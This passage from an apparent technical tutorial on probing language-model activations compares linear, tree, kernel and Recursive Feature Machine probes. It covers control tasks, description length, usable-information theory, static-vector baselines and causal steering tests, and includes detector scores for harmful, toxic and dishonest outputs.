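These shares become misleading when coordinates are correlated. If the activations contained an exact copy of $x_1$, the tree would use one of the two and give the other an importance of zero. With 30 copies, a forest might spread the 90% evenly among them, giving each 3%, and $x_2$ would appear to be the most important coordinate. The score also uses training data, so a split that helped only by chance counts as much as a useful one.

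Another importance score is computed without the training data, by shuffling one coordinate among the test prompts and measuring how far R² falls. It has the same problem with copies, even for a linear probe. Suppose a linear probe relies entirely on one coordinate that equals the target. Shuffling that coordinate lowers R² from 1 to −1. If there are 30 copies and ridge regression divides the weight equally among them, shuffling one copy lowers R² by only about 0.002. Shuffling correlated coordinates together avoids this problem. The pattern avoids it too, because every copy has the same covariance with the prediction and so gets the same entry as it would alone.

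Trees are also unsuitable for steering by gradient. The gradient is the vector of rates at which the prediction changes with each coordinate, and a tree's prediction is constant within a leaf. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. Averaging or adding many trees doesn't help, because the result is still constant between thresholds. The researcher could instead push an activation over a threshold, for example by raising $x_2$ from 2 to 4.6 in the example above. But changing one of 4,096 coordinates without changing the ones correlated with it may produce an activation that no real prompt would.

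### Support vectors as reference examples

An SVR probe with an RBF kernel predicts by comparing a new activation with its support vectors, so a researcher can list the training prompts that contribute most to a prediction. For example, the probe might date a song to 1994 largely because the song's activation resembles those of three other songs from the early 1990s.

This works only if a few support vectors dominate the prediction. With the default bandwidth and 4,096 independent coordinates, nearly all pairs of activations are about equally similar, so the support vectors with the largest coefficients top the list for every new prompt, whether or not they resemble it.

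Support vectors exclude every prompt whose error is below the tolerance, so they are a poor guide to what a typical song of a given year looks like. They are a good place to look for wrong labels, since a song whose date someone mistyped as 1875 would probably be among them.

### Local gradients

An RBF probe does have a useful gradient:

$$\nabla f(x)=2\gamma\sum_i \beta_i\,k(x_i,x)\,(x_i-x)$$

The gradient of a support vector regression probe with an RBF kernel points towards nearby support vectors with positive coefficients and away from those with negative ones. Unlike a linear probe's weights, this gradient can differ from one activation to the next.

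The earlier exclusive-or example shows how much it can differ. These are the gradients of the RBF probe that fitted all four statements:

| Statement | Coordinates (city is in the country, contains "not") | True? | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is not in France | (1, 1) | No | (−0.31, −0.31) |
| Paris is in France | (1, −1) | Yes | (0.31, −0.31) |
| Rome is not in France | (−1, 1) | Yes | (−0.31, 0.31) |
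| Rome is in France | (−1, −1) | No | (0.31, 0.31) |

The two false statements have opposite gradients, so no single direction makes both of them truer. The average of all four gradients is zero. Each gradient is reliable only for small steps. Moving "Paris is not in France" a long way along its gradient takes it to (−1, −1), the position of "Rome is in France", which is also false.

The covariance correction doesn't produce a direction here either. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to kernel ridge regression by taking the covariance between each input and the prediction. This gives one pattern for the whole probe, but it captures only the linear part of the relationship, so every covariance is zero for the exclusive-or.

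### Recursive Feature Machines

The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) summarises these local gradients without letting them cancel. It multiplies each gradient by its own transpose before averaging, which gives the average gradient outer product:

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

A gradient and its opposite have the same outer product, so they add in $M$ instead of cancelling. The eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the prediction changes most across the training data. For a linear probe, every gradient equals $w$, so the top eigenvector is the direction of the weights.

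For the exclusive-or, $M$ is about 0.1 times the identity matrix on the two relevant coordinates and would be zero on any irrelevant ones. The top two eigenvectors therefore identify the right plane, but because their eigenvalues are equal, neither eigenvector is meaningful on its own.

The RFM uses $M$ to improve the probe as well as to describe it:

1. Fit kernel ridge regression to the activations.
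2. Compute its gradient at every training activation and average the outer products to get $M$.
3. Multiply every activation by $M^{1/2}$, which stretches the directions that affect the prediction and shrinks the others.
4. Fit kernel ridge regression to the result and repeat.

The stretching addresses the main weakness of the RBF kernel, which is nearly linear when thousands of coordinates contribute equally to the distance. If $M$ reduces 4,096 coordinates to the two that matter, the kernel can fit an exclusive-or easily. But the first fit must depend at least slightly on those two coordinates for $M$ to stretch them.

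Mikhail Belkin, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced the method in *Science* in 2024. In a second *Science* paper, published in February 2026, they used the method to find and steer 512 concepts in language models, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

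### RFM scores beside linear ones

Before the journal version appeared, the team compared how well RFMs and linear probes detected harmful requests, toxic messages and dishonest answers. They ran eight rounds of the RFM at each layer, then either used the best layer or combined all the layers. The table gives F1 scores, each the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are true cases) and recall (the share of true cases that are flagged). In the last two columns, linear regression combines the layers.

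| Target and language model | RFM, best layer | Linear regression, best layer | Logistic regression, best layer | RFM, all layers | Linear regression, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Llama 8B | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 | 0.815 | 0.798 |
| Harmful, Llama 70B | 0.850 | 0.669 | 0.731 | 0.847 | 0.825 |
| Harmful, Gemma 9B | 0.736 | 0.684 | 0.736 | 0.788 | 0.725 |
| Toxic, Llama 8B | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.687 |
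| Toxic, Llama 70B | 0.686 | 0.734 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.754 |
| Toxic, Gemma 9B | 0.627 | 0.672 | 0.676 | 0.705 | 0.710 |
| Dishonest, Llama 8B | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.890 | 0.884 |
| Dishonest, Llama 70B | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.905 | 0.906 |
| Dishonest, Gemma 9B | 0.881 | 0.871 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.885 |

The RFM beat linear regression in five of the nine rows, whether the detectors used the best layer or all layers. The RFM did better on harmful requests, linear regression did better on toxic messages, and the scores on dishonest answers were almost equal. The largest gap, 0.850 for the RFM against 0.669 for linear regression, shrank to 0.847 against 0.825 when the detectors used every layer. Much of that gap may therefore come from a poor fit or a poor choice of layer for that one linear probe.

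The results on hallucinations were also mixed. On one benchmark, logistic regression across all layers was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the best RFM version. On another, the best RFM version scored 85.0% and linear regression 83.4%.

The RFM detector in the column for all layers projects each layer's activation onto one eigenvector and then takes a weighted sum of the projections, so its output is a weighted sum of activation coordinates. The kernel helped choose the weights, but a linear probe could have had the same ones. The RFM's wins in that column therefore aren't evidence that the models encode these concepts nonlinearly.

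The comparison with logistic regression was also uneven. The team tried 30 combinations of bandwidth and penalty for the RFM but left logistic regression's penalty at its default. When Gao and colleagues tuned that penalty, logistic regression's accuracy at the best layer averaged 87.4% over 42 combinations of model and dataset, against 87.1% for xRFM, the version of the RFM they tested. Logistic regression did better in 20 of the combinations, tied in six and did worse in 16. These results don't conflict with those of Belkin and colleagues, who used different datasets, but they suggest that tuning a linear probe can raise accuracy as much as switching to an RFM.

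### Steering with RFM directions

Belkin and colleagues also steered language models with the top eigenvector. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so they chose the sign that made projections onto it correlate positively with the labels. This would fail for an exclusive-or, where the correlation is zero.

One task was to make a model rewrite a Python program in JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the results. RFM directions did best overall, and the weights of linear and logistic regression did better than the difference in means. The difference in means is a pattern, so this result goes against the two-coordinate example, where the pattern was the cleaner direction. On translation into Chinese, German and Spanish, all the methods averaged between 3.75 and 3.95 out of 4, too close to the maximum to rank them.

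In another test, they asked Llama about "Newton" while steering it towards Cam Newton, the American football player. Llama described his career as a quarterback when steered with the RFM direction, but credited Newton with both the laws of motion and the invention of baseball when steered with the direction from linear regression. A few chosen examples like this are weak evidence about how the methods compare in general.

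The team also trained an RFM on the star ratings of Amazon reviews. Adding its direction changed the average rating in the reviews the models wrote, and intermediate steps produced intermediate ratings. They present this as an advantage over methods that need two classes, but ridge regression can also learn from numerical ratings.

### How stable the directions are

A direction is of little use if a slightly different dataset would give a different one. Gao and colleagues tested this by dropping a random 20% of the labelled examples, refitting the probe, and repeating this 20 times. They then measured the absolute cosine similarity between the resulting directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over layers, the similarity was 0.87 to 0.98 for tuned logistic regression (angles of roughly 11 to 30 degrees) and 0.73 to 0.83 for xRFM (roughly 34 to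 43 degrees), depending on the model and dataset. GCS, which estimates a distribution of directions, was the most stable, at 0.93 to 0.99.

Any two of the refitted probes shared about 80% of their examples, so directions from independent datasets would probably agree less. A highly stable direction isn't necessarily correct, since a very large penalty also gives stable weights.

The lower figures for xRFM may be partly due to using a single eigenvector. When the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the top eigenvector far within the plane spanned by the first two, even if the probe's predictions hardly change. Comparing the planes instead of the single vectors would show how much of the instability comes from this rotation.

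## What a probe's success or failure shows

Part of the case for linear probes is an argument about where the computation takes place. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a probe predicts the target on held-out data, some function that it can fit predicts the target from the activations.
2. A simple function does little computation itself.
3. Therefore the network did most of the computation.

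By this reasoning, a linear probe that recovers release years tells us more about the language model than an MLP or RBF probe does.

### Testing the premises

If a probe succeeds, some function of its inputs predicts the target well on data like the test data. However, a probe can fail even when such a function exists. For example, a regression tree's greedy search can miss the small tree that fits an exclusive-or, and SVR finds the best coefficients only for the kernel and bandwidth it is given. If a well-tuned ridge regression fails, either there are too few training prompts or no weighted sum of the inputs predicts the target well. A linear probe's failure is therefore easier to interpret than a tree's or an RBF probe's.

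The second premise assumes that we can rank probes by simplicity. We can rank linear probes and MLPs this way, since an MLP with enough hidden units can reproduce any weighted sum. But we can't rank trees and linear probes, so neither is a stricter test than the other. A tree with three splits can compute an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can, while a tree with 1,000 leaves can't approximate the sum of 4,096 independent coordinates.

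Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the input may already contain the target in a simple form. If every title in the data ended with its year, a linear probe on word counts would predict the years without any network.

### Processing cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the target $T$:

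$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the target before we know the activation, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. Apart from sampling error, a probe's average log loss on new data is at least $H(T\mid R)$, so its estimate of $I(T;R)$ is never too high. The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the closest estimate, whatever its complexity.

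But the same framework makes the answer uninteresting. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on an input can increase its mutual information with a target. If each input has its own activation, the activation determines the input, so no information is lost either. A song's title and performer determine its release year, so any network that gives every prompt a different activation has all the information about the years, even if its weights are random. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

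Their own measurements show how far real probes are from perfect. They trained MLPs to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from multilingual BERT's activations and from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT did better in only five of the languages. In English, the uncertainty about the tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, but in Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText.

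In theory, BERT must have at least as much information as fastText, because its activations also identify the word. The MLPs, trained on a limited number of labelled examples, failed to extract all of it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers define and measure how easy information is to extract.

### Usable information

One such measure restricts the functions that the probe may use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information about $Y$ that a family of predictors $\mathcal V$ can get from $X$ as

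$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The first term is the lowest average log loss that the family can achieve without $X$ as input, and the second is the lowest it can achieve with $X$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information.

For a numerical target, suppose $\mathcal V$ contains linear probes whose predictions have normally distributed errors with a fixed variance of ½. Xu and colleagues show that the usable information is then R² times the target's variance. If release years have a standard deviation of 20 and the best linear probe has an R² of 0.75, the usable information is 300. If the best function in a nonlinear family has an R² of 0.80, it is 320. Comparing R² is therefore a way to compare usable information, provided each probe comes close to the best function in its family.

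Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which is useless to most readers until someone decrypts it. Similarly, a neuron that combines two features makes information about their exclusive-or usable by a linear probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding may contain a lot of information but little that a restricted predictor can use.

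This helps only if the family of functions is restricted. An RBF probe with any bandwidth and unlimited support vectors can approximate every continuous function over a bounded region, so its usable information is close to the total, and the objection about processing applies again. In practice, the penalty and the number of training prompts restrict an RBF probe. The definition leaves out the number of prompts because it assumes that we can find the best function in the family.

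### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

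Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to ten weighted sums | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points more accurate on random tags. Its small advantage on the real task is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. Dropout, the usual method for restricting MLP probes, barely changed the MLP's selectivity, but cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised it considerably.

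A high control score shows that the probe could have relied on memorised words, but not that it did. Pimentel and colleagues also object that memorising is part of knowing a language, and that the best probe for a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising.

Results on another task support part of this objection. The task was to predict which word each word depends on. A one-layer MLP was 92.3% accurate, with a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which uses weighted products of the two words' coordinates, was 89.0% accurate, with a selectivity of 6.6. The bilinear probe would be the better choice on selectivity alone, but Hewitt and Liang conclude that some information about sentence structure isn't available to it.

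### Description length

An MLP may need far more examples or larger weights to learn random tags than real ones, even if it ends up almost as accurate. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes this effort in the score.

"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" describes a setup in which Alice has the activations and labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the code, she sends a small first block of labels without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The code is shorter when the probe needs fewer examples to learn to predict the labels.

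They tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers. The code lengths below come from a second version, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, but the online code gave similar results.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
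| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was 64% longer. The ranking by code length stayed the same across ten sizes of MLP, while accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them.

The online code works for any probe that gives a probability for each possible value. SVR and trees predict only a number, but the researcher can put a normal distribution around the prediction and estimate its width by cross-validation. A probe whose typical error is twice another's then needs one more bit per work.

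Suppose a ridge probe and an RBF probe have both been trained on the first 500 release years. On the next 500, the ridge probe's typical error is 10 years and the RBF probe's is 20, so the RBF code needs 500 more bits. Their errors are equal on the following 1,000. On the last 2,000, the RBF probe's error falls to 9.5 years while the ridge probe's stays at 10, which saves about 150 bits. The RBF probe is more accurate by the end, but its code is about 350 bits longer because it needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

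### Accuracy against complexity

A code length combines accuracy and effort into one number, and the balance between them depends on choices such as the assumed distribution of the probe's weights. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) instead plot accuracy against complexity and keep every probe that no other beats on both. They argue that neither measure is enough alone, because probing for accuracy only is the same as building the best system for the task, while under simplicity alone the best representation for predicting parts of speech is a vector with a separate coordinate for each word, which involves no network.

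One measure of complexity applies to every kind of probe, including SVR and trees. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the probe and records how well it fits the shuffled training data. For a numerical target, R² on the training set can measure this fit.

This measure shows that linear probes have no fixed complexity. With 4,000 prompts and 4,096 independent, standardised coordinates, the ridge probe's R² on shuffled training years is approximately

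$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4p/\lambda}}$$

where $p$ is the number of coordinates. It is close to 1 with a tiny penalty, 0.55 when $\lambda$ is 4,096 and 0.15 when $\lambda$ is 40,960. A tree with one split reaches only about 0.005, while a tree without a stopping rule reaches 1. A lightly penalised linear probe is therefore as complex by this measure as a fully grown tree.

### Random values for release years

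A control task for release years has to assign random years to something that recurs across titles. If the researcher gave each title its own random year, no probe could predict the years of held-out titles, and every control score would be about 0 or lower. Instead, she can draw one random year for each performer and assign it to all of that performer's works. With a random split, the control score then measures how well a probe can identify performers and memorise their assigned years. If she keeps each performer's works on one side of the split, no probe can predict the held-out years, and the control score falls to 0 or below.

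A linear probe can memorise these values too. Suppose there are 1,000 performers with linearly independent average activations. With 4,096 weights, the probe can reproduce all the random years exactly, as it could with the shuffled years. New songs by the same performers have slightly different activations, but the minimum-norm fit still has an R² of about 0.84 on them if the coordinates are independent and the variance within performers is half the variance between them. Reducing the activations to 100 components that don't depend on the random years would limit R² to about 0.10, because 100 weights can fit only about a tenth of the variance in 1,000 random values.

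An RBF probe's control score depends on its bandwidth. With scikit-learn's default bandwidth and independent coordinates, the probe is almost linear and should memorise about as well as a linear probe with a similar penalty. A narrower bandwidth makes memorising easier as long as new songs stay close to the performer's other songs.

A tree with eight leaves can't separate 1,000 performers. By the earlier estimates for lucky splits, it would explain roughly 15% of the variance in their random values. But a tree this small may also do badly on the real years. If its R² is 0.30 on the real task and 0.15 on the control, its selectivity is 0.15, the same as a ridge probe with scores of 0.75 and 0.60. The researcher should report both scores as well as the difference. She should also keep the settings she chose on the real task, since tuning them again for the control would test a different probe.

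### Untrained networks

Control tasks change the labels, while other controls change the probe's input. For example, training a probe on a network with random weights measures how much it can extract without anything the network learned. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but randomised the layers above them. Probes on the first layer then predicted parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the fully trained model. Random layers keep much of the information about each word and mix in some from its neighbours, which is enough to predict most tags.

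Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with linear and RBF probes in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*. Their data come from particle detectors that record the tracks of charged particles in three dimensions. ResNet and PointNet networks turned each event into a 512-dimensional vector. The probes were support vector classifiers, so the results are evidence about kernels in classification, not about SVR.

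The table gives accuracies on three tasks. Always choosing the most common class would score 54.3%, 48.2% and 51.7% respectively.

| Task | Network | Linear, random weights | Linear, trained | RBF, random weights | RBF, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type and energy of particle | ResNet | 91.1% | 97.8% | 93.2% | 98.0% |
| Type and energy of particle | PointNet | 99.8% | 99.99% | 99.3% | 99.99% |
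| Number of tracks | ResNet | 60.1% | 70.1% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| Number of tracks | PointNet | 80.1% | 83.5% | 83.9% | 88.9% |
| Three tracks or four | ResNet | 52.1% | 62.7% | 51.9% | 68.9% |
| Three tracks or four | PointNet | 87.2% | 89.9% | 89.7% | 95.0% |

A linear probe on the trained PointNet identified the particles almost perfectly, but it was nearly as accurate when PointNet's weights were random. Its success is therefore very weak evidence about what training did.

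Wheeler and colleagues measured how much a probe on a random network gained over always choosing the most common class, and how much more it gained from training the network. By macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all classes, the first gain was larger in all 16 comparisons for the linear probe and in 14 for the RBF probe. By accuracy, it was larger in 14 of 16 for both probes, because the random ResNet was hardly better than guessing at telling three tracks from four. The 16 comparisons reuse eight random baselines, so they are less independent than they appear.

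Training increased the RBF probe's advantage on the two track-counting tasks. For PointNet on the three-or-four-tracks task, it grew from 2.4 points to 5.1. Training may have added information that a linear probe can't fully extract. But Wheeler and colleagues used the same penalty for every probe, so tuning it for each probe might change the gap.

### Word associations as a baseline

An untrained network is a weak baseline for probes of facts about the world because it has learned nothing about which names go together. Static word vectors are a stronger baseline because they capture these associations without processing the prompt. Each word has a fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it.

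Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used them to reexamine Gurnee and Tegmark's data on places and historical figures. The linear probe was the same kind of tuned ridge regression. One baseline averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each name. Another used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article and so distinguishes people or places with the same name. These are the results for held-out names that have an article vector:

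| Representation | Latitude and longitude, R² | Typical error for places | Year of death, R² | Typical error for year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

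The article vectors nearly matched Llama-2-7B on the year of death. Fixed associations can therefore produce an R² of 0.80, so that score is not evidence that a language model has anything like a timeline. Llama-2-7B was clearly better on places. There, the article vectors had about the same R² as the smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B, but their typical error was twice as large, so comparing R² alone would have missed a real difference.

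Barenholtz also found that most of the accuracy came from broad groups. Predicting the average latitude of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96. Within centuries, no representation put the historical figures in a meaningful order. When the probe had to predict locations on a continent missing from its training data, every representation did worse than always predicting the average.

The comparison favours the article vectors in one respect, because Barenholtz matched each name to the correct article, while a language model has to infer which person or place the name refers to. Static vectors are also trained on text, so a language model that matches their scores may still have learned a lot. Given the baseline, though, a high score is not evidence of anything beyond word associations.

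All of Barenholtz's probes were linear. A researcher who reports that an RBF or tree probe does well on activations should fit the same kind of probe to static vectors, because a nonlinear probe may do better on both. She can also test what the activations add to the static vectors, for example by comparing a probe that has both with one that has only the static vectors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* formalises this addition as usable conditional information.

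### Predicting activations from the target

A decoding probe can succeed even if the target accounts for very little of the activation. Encoding probes measure how much it accounts for by predicting the activation's coordinates from the target.

A probe can depend on information that makes up only a small part of the activation. In Barenholtz's data, the century in which a historical figure died explained less than 4% of the variance in Llama-2-7B's activations, but removing everything that a linear map could predict from the century reduced the probe's R² for the year of death from 0.78 to almost 0.

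Trees and RBF SVR suit encoding better than decoding because an encoding probe's input is a single number instead of thousands of coordinates. If a model places the days of the week around a circle, a linear encoding probe given the day's number from 0 to 6 explains only a third of the variance in the two coordinates. A tree with seven leaves explains all of it. The gap shows that the average activation follows a curve as the day changes.

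An encoding probe can also mislead when properties are correlated. Recording styles change over time, so release year may predict coordinates that represent only genre. The researcher can include genre as another input and check how much the year still improves the prediction.

### What later layers can read

Some researchers defend linear probes on the grounds that a transformer's later layers also read the residual stream through weighted sums. Feed-forward neurons and attention heads both start with these sums, and the final layer computes the score of every possible next token as a weighted sum.

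*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) presents a theorem about features that appear in several contexts and that a linear map can recover, such as whether the text refers to France. The theorem states that the information about such a feature must lie in the same subspace in every context. It assumes that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that attention heads and the final layer read certain information through linear maps, and that the same weights apply in every context.

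The theorem assumes that a linear map can recover the feature. If that map's output is $w\cdot h$, changing the activation $h$ in any direction perpendicular to $w$ doesn't change the output, so the relevant information lies along $w$. The theorem doesn't show that every feature a transformer uses can be recovered this way.

The definition also lets the linear map recover any function of the feature's value, not only the value itself. For days of the week, the map could recover the sine of the day's angle instead of the day's number. A language model could also have a separate direction for each decade. A linear map could then identify the 1970s even though no single direction followed the years in order. So a linear probe for release year may fail even if the theorem applies to that feature.

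Later layers can also do more than take weighted sums. Attention multiplies two linear functions of the activations, and feed-forward layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron. Each feed-forward layer in the smallest Llama-2 model has 11,008 neurons, while computing an exclusive-or takes only two. The next layer could therefore use information that a linear probe misses.

Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 but replaced its linear final layer with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, compared with about 1% for random guessing. In other training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded. The MLP could use either form, so the linear probe's failure didn't mean the information was unavailable to the rest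 of the network.

An MLP probe with one hidden layer matches what a feed-forward layer can compute more closely than a linear probe does. Trees are a poor match because no part of a transformer sorts activations by thresholds on single coordinates of the residual stream. RBF SVR is also an unlikely match because it compares each activation with thousands of stored ones. If only a tree or an RBF probe recovers a target, we have little reason to think the next layer could recover it the same way.

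### Evidence of use

Even a close match between the probe and the next layer wouldn't show that the network uses the information. Imagine two networks with identical weights up to layer 20. In the first, later layers use the direction for release year to answer questions about dates. In the second, every later weight that could respond to that direction is zero. Both networks have the same activations at layer 20, so any probe there, whether linear, a tree or SVR, gets the same score on both, even though only the first network uses the direction.

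If a researcher changes the activation along the release-year direction, the answers change in a network that uses that direction but not in one that only encodes the release year there. The Othello and steering experiments described earlier are tests of this kind. Barenholtz's removal of century information is not, because Barenholtz measured its effect on a probe rather than on the language model's answers.

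Any large enough change to an activation can disrupt a language model's output, so the researcher should also move the activation the same distance in random directions and compare the results. If she raises the year by 20, answers about the date should shift later by about 20 years, while answers about the performer should stay the same. If nothing changes, the network may not use the direction, or it may have a copy of the information at another position or layer.

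### Reading the two results together

The table applies when the researcher has tuned both probes, kept related examples on the same side of the split and compared the scores with suitable baselines. None of the combinations shows that the network uses the information.

| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | What the results support | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Does equally well | The target is linearly accessible | Whether static vectors or an untrained network do as well |
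| Succeeds | Does clearly better | Some of the information is linearly accessible, and some needs a nonlinear function | Whether the nonlinear probe memorises groups, and whether a transformed target, such as a logarithm, closes the gap |
| Fails | Succeeds | The activations contain enough information to predict the target, but not as a weighted sum | Whether the probe calculates the target from simpler features, as with distance from coordinates, or whether different labels make it linear |
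| Succeeds | Fails | The target is linearly accessible, and the nonlinear probe is unsuitable or badly tuned | For trees, whether the information is spread over many coordinates; for SVR, the kernel and penalty |
| Fails | Fails | Neither probe can recover the target from this layer with these data | Other layers and token positions, more training examples, and whether the model can answer questions about the target at all |
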